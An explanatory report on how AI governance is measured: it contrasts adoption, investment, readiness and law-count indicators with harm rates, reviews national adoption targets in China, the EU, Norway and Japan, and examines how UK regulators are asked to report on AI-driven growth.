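# Judging AI governance by adoption or by harm: the indicators governments use and the alternatives

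## What does it mean to measure AI governance?

AI governance is the set of laws, institutions, standards and practices through which governments, and to some degree companies and international bodies, steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Figures cited as measures of it include the share of people or firms that use AI, investment in the technology, the number of laws that mention it, and country rankings that combine dozens of such numbers. Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026), who compile the Government AI Readiness Index for the British consultancy Oxford Insights, report that national governments, UNESCO and the G20 use their ranking as a benchmark of AI progress. Such measures are disputed because many of them rise whenever AI spreads, whether or not anyone is safer or better off for it.

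Whether a country governs AI well depends on what governing is for. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026), a ranking of 135 countries based on human rights, defines governing AI as ensuring that it benefits society while preventing and mitigating the harms it might cause. Both parts matter for measurement, because a country that banned AI outright would suffer few AI harms but gain nothing from the technology, and hardly anyone would consider it a model of good governance.

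### From money to lives

Evaluators of public programmes distinguish between inputs, outputs and outcomes. The OECD's *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results-Based Management for Sustainable Development* (2024) defines inputs as the financial, human, material and institutional resources that go into a programme. Outputs are the products and services it produces. Outcomes are the short-term and medium-term effects of those outputs, and the glossary calls longer-term effects "impacts". Here "outcome" covers both. In AI governance, the salaries of forty inspectors are an input, the audits they complete are an output, and a fall in the number of people wrongly denied benefits by a faulty system is an outcome. So is a rise in the number of cancers that doctors catch early.

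A government has less control at each step along this chain. The OECD notes that outputs are "within the control of the implementing team" and attributable to it. A parliament can pass a law, but whether fewer people come to harm also depends on what companies sell, how people use it and how capable the systems become. To credit a government with an outcome, an evaluator has to estimate what would have happened without the policy, which is hard. Officials therefore have a legitimate reason to report outputs, because they can count them within months and show that the work was theirs.

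The drawback of measuring outputs is that they may not lead to better outcomes. An older set of OECD working definitions separates efficiency, which relates inputs to outputs, from effectiveness, which relates outputs to outcomes. An agency can be very efficient at producing audits that change nothing. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University gives Hurricane Katrina as an example. The recovery effort treated the broken levee as the hazard and produced a flood control system costing $14.5 billion, although hollowed-out public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to nearly 1,400 deaths. The essay argues that AI safeguards can fail in the same way. Each developer or user reduces the hazards in its own component, but the total harm may not fall because it arises from how the components and the people around them interact. The essay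 argues from cases and doesn't estimate how often this happens in AI, but the cases are enough to show that a list of safeguards isn't proof of safety.

AI governance is also hard to measure because officials write the rules before anyone can observe the results, as *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) points out. The title borrows two Sanskrit terms from the economist Amartya Sen, who used *niti* for just institutions and *nyaya* for justice in people's actual lives. Until outcomes can be observed, the paper's framework examines the preconditions of protection: whether a policy names a harm, whether anyone tracks it, and whether a person who suffers it can complain to an office and has some prospect of correction. A policy may, for example, name discrimination as a danger but assign nobody to count cases. These checks still measure outputs, but they are much closer to measuring outcomes than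 a count of laws is.

### Where four common indicators sit

Diffusion is the spread of AI use through an economy, a population or a government. A diffusion metric is any indicator that rises when people use, buy, build or prepare for more AI.

The simplest diffusion metric is the adoption rate, the share of people, firms or agencies that report using AI. It is hard to interpret without knowing which group was measured and what counted as use. ComplexDiscovery, a trade news site, reported from Stanford University's AI Index that generative AI had reached 53 percent of the population within three years and that 88 percent of surveyed organisations had adopted AI. These percentages describe different groups, so they do not show that firms are ahead of households. Whether adoption counts as an outcome depends on the policy being assessed. It is an outcome for a programme meant to get small firms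 to use AI, but for one meant to protect people from faulty AI, it is closer to a measure of exposure, the number of people the technology could help or hurt.

AI investment is mainly an input to the AI industry rather than to AI governance. ComplexDiscovery puts private AI investment in 2025 at about $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. That money pays for building and selling AI, and a budget for inspecting it would be separate and far smaller. The comparison also omits state investment. Iida and colleagues put Chinese state investment in the domestic chip industry, through a single national fund, at over $140 billion.

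A readiness score rates how well prepared a country is to use and manage AI. The Oxford Insights index scores 195 countries on 69 indicators under six headings: policy capacity, governance, AI infrastructure, public sector adoption, development and diffusion, and resilience. It combines inputs (such as computing capacity and skills), outputs (such as strategies) and some measures of adoption.

Most readiness scores are composite indices, which rescale many indicators, weight them and combine them into one number. Adeleke and colleagues use this method in an index of responsible AI, rather than readiness. They convert every indicator to a scale from 0 to 100. Within each of five subject areas, they then give government policy a weight of 60 percent, the work of civil society organisations 10 percent, and general conditions such as the rule of law 30 percent. A country that scores 80, 50 and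 40 on these three parts gets an area score of 0.6 × 80 + 0.1 × 50 + 0.3 × 40 = 65. A country with much weaker AI policy and much stronger general conditions, scoring 60, 50 and 80, also gets 65, so the single number lets readers compare the two countries but hides how they differ.

The number of AI laws is an output, and the only one of the four indicators that is not a diffusion metric. Our World in Data's *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2025* (2026) covers the G20 countries. The underlying method is to search legislative websites for terms such as "artificial intelligence", add manual checks, and count each enacted law once. A law that subsidises AI research therefore adds as much to the total as one that restricts face recognition, and the publisher cautions that the number does not capture the laws' importance. The count can also rise while rules loosen.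 In the United States, state legislatures passed a record number of AI-related bills while federal policy moved towards deregulation, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

Reading AI laws reveals much that counting them misses. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines primary legal texts, provision by provision, in jurisdictions that host no developer of the most advanced models. Sixteen of the twenty had provisions in at least three of the four areas studied: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. But only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law, and almost every body set up to evaluate AI models lacked the power to act on its findings.

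None of these indicators measures harm. Every indicator is approximate, as the OECD glossary states, and that alone is not a fault. But two countries could have the same levels of adoption, investment and readiness, and the same number of laws, even if AI had injured ten people in one and ten thousand in the other.

### The vocabulary of harm

Counting harm requires agreement on what to count. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, wrote the definitions that the OECD uses. An AI incident is an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which the "development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems" leads, "directly or indirectly", to harm of one of these kinds:

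- injury or harm to the health of a person or group, including mental health;
- disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is an event or circumstance of the same sort that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident", so near misses count as hazards. An event that causes death or serious harm to health is a serious AI incident. The definition of an AI incident covers deliberate misuse as well as malfunction, and it counts hate speech and disinformation as breaches of rights. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) kept the wording and used it as the basis for 29 incident-reporting criteria, so that countries could compare records.

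A harm rate is the number of harms divided by the opportunities for harm, as in crashes per million miles. An incident count lacks that denominator, so it can't show on its own whether each use of AI became riskier. Schwab and colleagues cite the AI Incident Database, an incomplete public catalogue, which recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up 55 percent from 233 in 2024. The risk per use may have fallen if people used AI twice as much in 2025, but it probably rose if use grew by only a tenth.

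Harm reduction here means making harm from AI less frequent and less severe. The phrase has an older, separate meaning in public health, where it refers to an approach to drug use.

### An AI triage tool in the hospitals

In a hypothetical example, a government buys an AI tool that sorts emergency patients by urgency and offers it to all 200 public hospitals. Before using it, each hospital must complete a risk assessment, train its staff and name a doctor responsible for its use. The money spent on the tool and the hours of training are inputs, the installed tools and completed risk assessments are outputs, and what happens to patients is the outcome.

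| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals using the tool | 40 of 200 (20%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |
| Users that completed every required check | 30 of 40 (75%) | 152 of 160 (95%) |
| Patients the tool sorted | 1,000,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Patients seriously harmed because the tool ranked them too low | 50 | 320 |
| Harm rate per 100,000 patients | 5 | 8 |

An official who reports adoption describes year 2 as a triumph because four times as many hospitals use the tool. A compliance report is also favourable, since nearly all of them now follow the rules. But the harm rate has risen by 60 percent. These results can all be true. Perhaps the hospitals that joined late were rural and treated older patients than those in the data the tool learned from, and the required checks covered paperwork and training but not the tool's accuracy on local patients.

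Each of the 320 cases is a serious AI incident in the OECD's sense. If a nurse notices that the tool has ranked a heart attack as a minor complaint and overrules it in time, the event is a hazard, and the table does not record it. *Computable Gap Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Governance in Children's Centres* (2026) draws a similar distinction in services for children. It classes the share of systems that pass a risk review before launch as a process metric and the rate of adverse events as an outcome metric. It recommends using both, along with figures on how well the service handles complaints and corrects errors.

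The harm rate is also incomplete, because it does not show how patients would have fared without the tool. If nurses working alone would have made the same kind of harmful error for 10 patients in every 100,000, the expected number harmed among four million patients was 400. In that case the tool spared 80 people, and its rapid spread did good even as its record worsened. If the nurses' rate would have been 6, the expected number was 240, and the tool harmed 80 more people. An evaluator would also want to know whether the tool shortened waiting times for everyone else, a benefit that a harm rate does not measure.

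Suppose that in year 3 the government withdraws the tool from the 60 hospitals with the worst results. Adoption drops from 80 to 50 percent, while compliance stays at 95 percent. The remaining hospitals sort 2.5 million patients, and the tool's errors seriously harm 100 of them, or 4 per 100,000. Year 3 is the government's worst year on the adoption measure since the programme began to expand.

### Claiming to measure governance, and being read that way

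The adoption figure in the example was accurate throughout. Such a figure may accurately measure how far AI has spread and still be a poor measure of governance. Governments have reasons to want AI to spread, chiefly the gains they expect in productivity and public services, and a government with that aim needs to track adoption. The problem arises when someone cites the figure as evidence that a country governs AI well. It would be fair evidence if wider use reliably went with less harm and more benefit, which is an empirical question.

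Some publishers say that their indices measure governance. Adeleke and colleagues present theirs as an assessment of responsible AI governance, but state that it records the existence and characteristics of governance measures and does not directly assess their effectiveness or the real-world impacts of AI systems. The index comes closest to measuring harm when it deducts 4 to 10 percent from the final score of any country whose government has deployed systems that pose unacceptable risks, such as social scoring. This penalty applies to 35 countries. It depends on publicly documented cases, so a secretive government can escape it, and it counts deployments but not the people they affected. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also grades governments, and on governance structures it reserves the top tier for "a complete governance structure with sustained outputs". Its indicators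 of organisation and resources include a permanent body responsible for AI, a public budget and a published inspection report. Both indices therefore measure governance only if the term means the institutions and measures a government has in place, rather than their results.

Oxford Insights asks a different question in its index: "To what extent can a government harness AI to benefit the public?" CADE's *Oxford's Government AI Readiness Index 2025 released*, a summary by a civil-society project on digital policy, nonetheless presents the ranking as showing how well governments are placed to "adopt and govern" AI. That reading has some basis, since the index's six headings include governance and resilience, which covers preparation for new risks. But Iida and colleagues attribute the United States' first place to its private sector, research institutions and computing infrastructure. The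 score under the governance heading is therefore a better guide to governance than the overall rank.

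## Which adoption targets have governments set?

Some governments have promised that AI adoption will reach a set level by a set year. China, the European Union and Norway have each put a percentage in an official text. News agencies reported percentages in a draft of Japan's national plan, but the plan that the cabinet adopted contains none. Uzbekistan is instead aiming for a place in an international ranking, and Britain has asked its regulators to show how they help AI-driven growth. A percentage target needs a baseline and clear definitions of users and use, but the official texts often leave out at least one of these.

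### China's target for devices and agents

In August 2025, China's central government, the State Council, released its opinions on the "AI+" initiative (State Council, 2025). The opinions are a directive to ministries and provincial governments. The State Council wants the penetration rate of "new generation smart terminal devices" and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. For 2035 it promises a "new intelligent economy and smart society" but sets no numerical target.

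The State Council does not define "penetration" in its 70 percent target for 2027. It gives connected cars, AI-powered phones and computers, robots, smart home devices and wearables as examples of the devices it has in mind. But it does not say what the 70 percent is a share of, so it could be people, households, firms or devices sold in a year. In a hypothetical city, 75 of every 100 adults own a phone with built-in AI and 10 of every 100 firms run an AI agent. The city has already met the target if penetration means the share of adults with these phones, but it is 60 points short if penetration means the share of firms with agents.

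The target also has no baseline, so nobody can say how much of the 70 percent China had already reached when it set the target. Analysts at the United States Studies Centre, an Australian research institute, found no guidance on how officials will measure penetration. They add that regions may adapt the policy to their own conditions, and that the short deadline gives institutions a reason to start AI projects at once. Unless Beijing issues a common definition, provinces could report progress on different things.

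### The European Union's three technologies

Decision (EU) 2022/2481, the legal act that set up the Digital Decade Policy Programme 2030, contains the EU's target. By 2030, at least 75 percent of enterprises in the Union should have taken up "one or more" of cloud computing services, big data and artificial intelligence. Because a firm that uses cloud services but not AI counts toward the target, the EU could reach it without any more firms adopting AI.

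In the latest figures, from the European Commission's *2026 State of the Digital Decade package* (2026), 46.7 percent of enterprises use cloud computing, 39.9 percent use data analytics and nearly 20 percent use AI. The target is for 75 percent of firms to use at least one of the three, and many firms use more than one. The combined share could therefore be anywhere from 46.7 percent, if every firm with data analytics or AI also uses the cloud, to 100 percent, if the three groups overlap as little as possible. A large overlap is much more likely, but the EU's distance from its target cannot be calculated from these three figures alone.

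The Commission also reports that AI adoption "increased by 48%" in 2025. That is growth relative to the year before, so the share rose by about 6.5 percentage points, from about 13.5 percent to about 20 percent.

This is one of the EU's digital targets. The Commission reports on progress towards them every year and makes recommendations to each country. Member states have drawn up national roadmaps with 1,934 measures worth €289.3 billion. In 2027 the Commission will review the targets themselves, partly to take account of new legislation.

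### Norway's target for its own agencies

Norway's government set a target for its own agencies rather than for firms or the public. It wants every agency to use AI by 2030, up from a baseline of 43 percent, according to its national digitalisation strategy for 2024 to 2030. This target is easier to interpret than China's because the number of agencies is known and the goal covers all of them.

Counting by agency still hides differences in size and in how AI is used. A tax authority with thousands of staff counts as much as a small directorate. An agency where one office translates letters with a chatbot would count the same as one that uses AI to choose which benefit claims to investigate, where errors could cost people their income. A target of 100 percent also counts an agency as a failure if it tests the available tools and sensibly decides against them.

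### Japan's missing percentages

In a draft of its first national AI plan, reported in early December 2025, Japan's government aimed to raise the share of the public using AI to 50 percent at first and eventually to 80 percent (Jiji Press, *Japan Aims to Raise Public AI Use to 80 Pct*; Kyodo News, *Japan aims to raise usage of AI to 80%*, 2025). Neither agency reported a year for either target. Kyodo News gave a baseline from a government white paper, which found that 26.7 percent of individuals used generative AI in fiscal 2024. The draft also included a goal of about 1 trillion yen ($6.4 billion) in private investment.

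Within days, Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (2025) gave a different account. It reported that some participants at an expert panel meeting asked for numerical targets, including one for the rate of AI use among citizens. The government refused, saying it was too early.

The official texts confirm the refusal. Neither percentage appears in the Cabinet Office's undated draft, *人工知能基本計画（案）*, in the version that went to the government's AI headquarters on 19 December, or in the plan that the cabinet adopted four days later, the Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025). The 80 percent target therefore comes from a draft that reporters saw, not from Japan's first plan as adopted. The adopted plan includes an ambition to spread a "try it out first" mindset across all generations and a promise to "set appropriate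 benchmarks and conduct monitoring". The undated draft lacks that promise, so officials may have added it in place of numbers, although the documents give no reason.

The government intended to be more specific in the next edition. Jiji Press reported in *Japan Govt Adopts 1st Basic Plan on AI* (2025) that the government hoped to draw up a road map with an investment target by the summer. *人工知能基本計画の改定に向けて* (2026), the Cabinet Office's April slides on revising the plan, records advice from the office's working groups. One comment was that it is very important to set key performance indicators, the figures an organisation uses to track its progress. Another was that nobody had worked out how much more investment Japan needed. The method suggested there was to start from the best existing examples, estimate how far productivity would rise if every company used AI that well, and work back to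 the investment and AI use required.

The second plan, the Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), followed on 14 July 2026. It repeats the earlier promise of benchmarks word for word but names none. Slides from the same month, the Cabinet Office's *ＡＩ政策の現状* (2026), still present setting indicators as a future task. A footnote in the plan gives economic projections by other government councils, with no commitment attached. They include a rise of 0.2 percentage points in productivity growth as AI adoption speeds up, and tens of trillions of yen in related investment by fiscal 2040. The plan's only figure on actual use is the 180,000 government employees it describes as advancing AI use through GENAI, the state's own generative AI platform.

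Japan's adoption goal is not measurable. The Cabinet Office wants "almost all citizens" to use AI routinely, but doesn't define "almost all" or "routinely". Adoption rates still influence its policy, since the Cabinet Office cites a widening gap with other countries in usage and private investment as a reason to act now.

### How a survey makes an adoption rate

An adoption rate depends on the population surveyed, the question asked and which answers make a person or firm a user. Each choice can change the rate by more than a year of real growth does.

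The EU measures AI adoption by firms with an annual survey, which national statistical offices run and Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, compiles. The survey asks whether an enterprise uses any of several AI technologies, such as text mining, speech recognition or image recognition, and one "yes" is enough for the enterprise to count as an adopter. A company that tried a transcription tool in one department therefore counts the same as a bank that uses AI to make its credit decisions.

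The survey leaves out enterprises with fewer than ten people, which make up more than nine in ten EU firms. Suppose, for example, that an economy has 1,000 firms, of which 940 have fewer than ten people, and that 47 of those small firms and 12 of the 60 larger ones use AI. The adoption rate is 20 percent among the larger firms and 5.9 percent among all firms. A government that wants to know how many workers come into contact with AI might prefer the first figure, since larger firms employ more people each, but it should not describe 20 percent as the share of all businesses that use AI.

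Two official figures for companies' AI use differ widely, probably because the surveys behind them reached very different companies or counted very different answers as "use". In its July slides, the Cabinet Office cites a survey by Japan's communications ministry in which 90.3 percent of German companies used generative AI for work in 2024. The Commission's later figure for the whole EU is nearly 20 percent, even though it covers more kinds of AI. German firms may be ahead of the EU average, but hardly by a factor of more than four.

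Surveys of individuals vary just as widely. Three recent sources give figures for Japan, and two of them also cover China:

| Source | Who counts as a user | Japan | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communications ministry survey, 2024 | People who have ever used generative AI | 26.7% | 81.2% |
| Microsoft estimate, first quarter of 2026 | Share of the population using generative AI | 22.5% | 16.4% |
| Consumer Commission survey, February 2026 | People aged 10 and over who use generative AI | 55% | not covered |

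The Cabinet Office prints the ministry's and Microsoft's figures on consecutive slides. China leads Japan by 54.5 points in the ministry's survey but trails it by about 6 points in Microsoft's estimate. It is not plausible that four-fifths of Chinese users gave up AI in under two years. The ministry's figure includes people who tried a chatbot once, long ago, whom a measure of current use might exclude. Microsoft also bases its estimate on usage data from its own products, adjusted for each country, which may miss many people in China, where domestic services dominate.

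Japan would already have passed the draft plan's 50 percent goal in early 2026, had the goal stayed in the final version, according to a survey by the Consumer Commission, a government advisory body. The survey put use at 55 percent less than two months after the cabinet adopted the plan. Microsoft's estimate for the same quarter was less than half the goal. The commission screened 30,001 people and then put detailed questions to 1,442 users over the internet, as the news site 客観日本 reported in *10代中心 55％に利用者急増* (2026).

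Whether a country meets its target also depends on how often people must use AI to be counted. About 70 percent of the users in the commission's survey said they used it at least once a week. Seventy percent of the 55 percent is roughly 39 percent of the population, which is again below the 50 percent goal. This estimate is rough because the commission surveyed equal numbers of men and women in each of seven age groups, and real users are not spread so evenly. Still, a minister who could choose between "uses AI" and "uses AI every week" after seeing the results could decide whether the target was met. A target should therefore specify the question, the population and the minimum frequency of use before anyone collects the data.

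### Targets for harm in the same documents

The Chinese, European and Japanese texts all discuss risk, but none sets a numerical target for reducing harm or the number of AI incidents.

| Text | Adoption target | Numbers on safety or harm |
|---|---|---|
| China, "AI+" opinions (2025) | Over 70% by 2027 and over 90% by 2030, for devices and agents | None |
| EU, Digital Decade programme and 2026 report | 75% of enterprises using cloud, big data or AI by 2030 | No target; poll results on public concern |
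| Japan, first plan (2025) | None | Roughly double the staff of the AI Safety Institute |
| Japan, second plan (2026) | None; benchmarks promised | More staff, with no number |

In its numbered point on security, the State Council tells officials to prevent risks from opaque models, hallucinations (false statements that an AI system presents as fact) and algorithmic bias. It also calls for systems for monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response. The point sets no figure or deadline, so nobody could later show that a province had failed to meet it. A province's shortfall against the 70 percent penetration target could be shown, but only once someone had defined penetration.

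The European Commission says that digital transformation increases risks to society, and the figures it offers measure public opinion. In a 2026 poll, 87 percent of respondents thought democracy was under threat from deepfakes, other AI-generated content, disinformation and manipulation online, and four in five wanted careful regulation of AI. These answers help in judging public support for regulation, but they don't measure how many people deepfakes have defrauded. Concern could rise while fraud fell, or the reverse.

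Japan's first plan is the only one of these texts that sets a number for a safety measure. The Cabinet Office promised to "immediately" double the staff of the AI Safety Institute, which evaluates AI models. It named Britain's AI Security Institute as the benchmark, with about 200 people and an initial budget of about £100 million. According to Asia News Network, the Japanese institute had roughly 30 staff at the time, so doubling would take it to about 60, less than a third of the British figure. Staffing is an input, and although more staff should make it easier to find dangerous faults in AI models, a government can meet a staffing target even as harm from AI increases.

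The second plan, from July 2026, calls for recruiting more technical experts but no longer gives a number, although the Cabinet Office's slides from the same month still describe the doubling as planned. The April slides propose that the institute's mission be to have the information and technology needed for trustworthy AI, and so to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. Preventing harm to life and property comes third among its supporting aims, after spreading trustworthy products and strengthening Japanese industry. If the government judged the institute by that mission, it could end up using adoption to measure safety work as well.

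The same slides include a more promising task for the institute, which would collect and analyse AI incidents, especially in sectors where a malfunction could do great damage, such as power grids and transport. It would also contribute to the OECD's incident reporting. In the second plan, the Cabinet Office adds that the government will gather information on risk incidents at its AI headquarters and expand advice services for people harmed by AI. With consistent records from these sources, Japan could build the baseline needed to set a target for harm.

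A government without a harm target may still address safety in other ways. The EU regulates risky uses of AI through a separate law, the AI Act, and China's State Council refers to the country's existing security assessments and filing rules. Governments also have a practical reason to start with adoption. A survey can produce an adoption rate within months, while a target to halve AI-related injuries requires an existing count of those injuries. Japan's government thought it too early to set a target for AI use, even though its own ministry publishes survey results on it, and it had no comparable figure for harm.

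## How are regulators and public agencies judged on AI?

British ministers have asked regulators to report every year on how they have helped AI-driven growth. The request covers bodies whose main job is to prevent harm, including those responsible for the safety of railways, aircraft, medicines and workplaces. In the United States, federal agencies report on their own use of AI and must meet set conditions before using it for decisions that affect people's rights or safety.

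### From a recommendation to 19 letters

The British request began with the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), which the entrepreneur Matt Clifford drew up for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). One of its 50 recommendations was that all regulators should publish each year how they had "enabled innovation and growth driven by AI". Clifford suggested three metrics, none of which concerns harm: how long a regulator takes to publish guidance, how long it takes to make licence decisions, and what resources it gives to AI work.

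Clifford warned that regulators might still lack the incentive to promote innovation on the scale the government wanted. If so, he thought ministers should consider a central body with a "higher risk tolerance", which could license trials of AI products, override the rules of individual sectors and take on the liability. A regulator that reported slow approvals would give ministers a reason to bypass it.

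A year later, on 28 January 2026, the government acted on the recommendation. The technology and business secretaries sent letters asking regulators for a plan by May and a report every year after that, based on the template *How will regulators enable safe AI-powered innovation* (Kendall and Kyle, 2026). The 19 recipients, listed in *How will regulators support safe AI-powered innovation* (UK government, 2026), include the Health and Safety Executive, the Civil Aviation Authority and the Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals and care homes.

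The ministers suggested four steps for the plans:

- guidance on how existing rules apply to AI;
- approval processes that suit AI products, including products that change after approval;
- anonymised or synthetic data for developers;
- sandboxes, which are supervised trials of products that the normal rules might hold back.

The annual reports should cover "key actions, outcomes, transparent metrics, and lessons learned", and identify any regulatory barriers still to remove. The ministers did not say which metrics they wanted. They asked for evidence of innovation and growth, and their request does not mention accidents, injuries or complaints, though a regulator could include accidents under "outcomes".

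Departments could adapt the letter to each regulator. The version for the aviation regulator (Alexander, Kendall and Kyle, 2026, *AI-driven innovation*) also carries the transport secretary's name, but its requests are almost word for word the same and it adds no measure of safety. In March a junior minister, Narayan (2026, *Artificial Intelligence*), told Parliament that the letters had asked for "clear, ambitious goals to enable safe AI adoption", but the published template does not mention goals.

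### What the regulators offered to measure

The rail regulator replied with the *Safe AI Innovation Action Plan 2026* (Office of Rail and Road, 2026), which lists six actions, each with a target quarter. The regulator will publish a digital safety strategy, update its guidance on how rail safety law applies to AI, and report on how companies use AI when they seek authorisation for new trains and track. It will also use AI to analyse passenger complaints, ask data suppliers what stops them from publishing data, and report on whether sandboxes would help. Anyone will be able to check whether the regulator met these deadlines, but the plan sets no numerical target for results, whether in approval times, AI use or accidents.

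The Health Research Authority, which oversees the ethical review of health research, gives two numerical targets in its *Plan to enable safe, AI-powered innovation in health and social care research* (2026). It aims to cut the share of people who report duplicated checks when setting up a study by 20 percent, and to keep satisfaction among its volunteers and public contributors at or above 80 percent. Both measures come from its existing strategy for 2025 to 2028 and cover all its work. The authority could therefore meet the duplication target because ordinary drug trials became easier to set up, even if nothing changed for AI research.

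Breeden and Woods (2026), two deputy governors of the Bank of England, replied for the Bank and for the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers. The closest thing to a metric in their letter is a survey of AI adoption by financial firms, which the Bank runs every two years with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), and they set no target for it.

Their letter also gives reason to doubt that there are many barriers to remove. In an earlier consultation, many respondents saw no regulatory barriers to safe and responsible adoption. At three roundtables with banks and insurers in late 2025, most participants saw no need yet for detailed rules on AI, and most saw no case for a Bank sandbox. These are regulated firms, which have a strong incentive to report any barriers they meet. A regulator in this sector might therefore have few removed barriers to report, through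 no fault of its own.

The aviation regulator already collects much of the information that a safety measure would need. In *Enabling Safe AI-Driven Innovation in UK Aviation* (2026), Stephen Hillier, chair of the Civil Aviation Authority, writes that the authority received about 60,000 mandatory occurrence reports in 2024. Most describe something that could endanger a flight if nobody corrected it. The authority is working on using AI to find trends in these reports, but Hillier does not propose to count the ones in which AI played a part. In this reply to the ministers' letter, sent less than two weeks later, he instead makes AI adoption in aerospace a strategic priority for the year and promises initial guidance early in 2027. He also promises to publish clearer ambitions and timelines by May.

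The table sorts the measures in these four replies, along with growth goals that the health department published separately for the medicines regulator.

| Source | Activity | Adoption | Speed of approval | Safety outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Rail and Road | Six actions with deadlines | None | None, though it will study whether AI could speed up its assessments | None |
| Health Research Authority | Updated guidance and a tool for deciding what counts as research | None | 20% reduction in reports of duplicated checks (the nearest measure) | None |
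| Breeden and Woods | Roundtables and an expert group's report | Survey every two years, with no target | None | None |
| Civil Aviation Authority | Guidance due early in 2027 | None | None | None |
| Health department's goals for the medicines regulator | New rules, sandboxes and events | Number of AI medical devices reaching the market | Time limits for decisions on medicines and clinical trials | None |

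### Counting devices at the medicines regulator

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has the clearest diffusion metric of the five. It decides which medicines may be sold in Britain and regulates medical devices, including AI that helps diagnose disease. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) economic growth goals* (2026) commits the agency to a new framework for healthcare AI. The agency will judge the framework's success by the number of AI medical devices that enter the market through British approval routes or through foreign approvals. From April 2027, if new regulations are in place, it will also track devices that use the British route, as a measure of "the UK's attractiveness for healthcare AI innovation".

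The same goals include time limits, such as deciding 95 percent of national medicines licences within 210 days. They contain several commitments to "safe and effective" products but no target for misdiagnoses, injuries or product recalls. The goals date from Keir Starmer's government, which ended in 2026.

A count of devices does not measure how good they are. Suppose 100 AI devices reach the market in one year and 5 turn out to be unsafe, then 150 reach it the next year and 30 are unsafe. The agency's measure has improved by 50 percent. Patients have gained 25 more safe devices than the year before, but also six times as many unsafe ones. Whether patients are better off depends on how much good and harm each device does.

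HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reports that an independent commission on healthcare AI received 761 responses to its call for evidence, and that 73 percent of respondents disagreed that the current framework was sufficient to ensure safety. People who answer such calls choose to do so and often have a grievance or an interest, so the figure does not represent the public or the medical profession as a whole. The commission later recommended stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA, according to the UK government's *Independent commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint to accelerate safe*. Ministers could grant those powers and still judge the agency by how many devices become available.

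By contrast, Care Quality Commission (CQC) inspectors look at whether hospitals and care homes provide safe care that meets the required standards. CQC's *Artificial intelligence in health and social care* (2026) states that "the absence or presence of AI does not predict a specific rating", so using AI does not raise a hospital's rating unless it improves care.

### What "safe" adds

The ministers wrote "safe" before "AI innovation" throughout their letter, explaining that effective adoption "relies on citizens' confidence in its safety". But public confidence may not match actual safety. A publicity campaign might raise confidence in a faulty product, and one widely reported accident might destroy confidence in a product safer than what it replaced. None of the four suggested steps requires a regulator to find out whether AI is hurting anyone.

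The word means more in the regulators' own plans, mainly because it refers to existing laws. The Office of Rail and Road expects rail companies to manage the risks of AI within their safety management systems, as they do older hazards. If a company used AI to look for cracks in the track, for example, it would have to consider what happens when the AI misses one. Better guidance could make a practical difference, since a review of the rail safety regulations found that few people in the industry knew about the help already available.

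The ICO (2026), which enforces data protection law, plans a code of practice on AI and guidance on AI agents. Ward, in *Artificial Intelligence*, a summary for the law firm Burges Salmon, expects the code to become the standard by which the regulator judges organisations. But when the ICO (2026) wrote about its contribution to economic growth that January, it estimated that it had generated about £233 million of economic value for business over five years. That estimate covers all its work, not only AI. A comparable figure for the privacy breaches it had prevented would be much harder to produce.

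"Safe" therefore limits what companies may do, but it has not changed what regulators count. A company that ignores its safety duties can face enforcement, but if AI accidents became more common across a sector, the regulator could still send ministers a complete annual report that covered only guidance published and barriers removed.

A single project can combine these aims. According to *Britain's health and safety regulator to create its first ever joint industry* (2026), the Health and Safety Executive is helping to write guidance on robots that work alongside people, partly so that businesses will use more of them. Whether using more robots is a good result would depend on whether injuries per hour of work fell or rose.

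### The case for asking regulators about growth

A regulator also does harm when it keeps a useful product off the market, though the victims are hard to identify. Suppose a new tool would prevent 20 deaths from stroke every month, and the regulator takes twelve months to approve it when six would have been enough. During the extra six months, 120 people die whom the tool would have saved. No incident database records these deaths, because the tool was not in use. DSIT made a version of this argument in the 2025 plan, warning that ineffective regulation could hold back adoption in medicine. Publishing approval times exposes such delays.

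Approval times are also a fairer test of a regulator than accident totals because, like other outputs, they are largely within its control.

Safety law still applies alongside the request for growth reports. Hillier describes the aviation regulator's approach as consistent with its statutory duties on safety, security and consumer protection, and the rail regulator says its own approach is consistent with its duties. Ministers also still ask about regulators' statutory duties. HM Treasury's *Financial Conduct Authority* (2026), the record of a review meeting that February, shows a Treasury minister discussing the FCA's performance against its statutory objectives as well as the government's economic policy.

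These are good reasons to ask regulators about growth, but they don't justify leaving harm out of the same report. Approval times reveal one kind of mistake, which is delaying a useful product too long. A regulator can cut approval times by working more efficiently or by checking less, and only a record of what happened to users afterwards would show which it had done.

Reporting duties also compete for scarce staff. Legal Futures' *LSB exposes "expectation-reality gap" with legal AI* reports that the Legal Services Board, which oversees the regulators of lawyers, has its own plan to unlock growth through "safe AI innovation". According to the Law Gazette, the board warned in that plan that limited funding and a lack of specialist expertise were holding regulators back. A regulator with three AI specialists may have to choose between investigating complaints and writing guidance, and ministers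 will count only the guidance.

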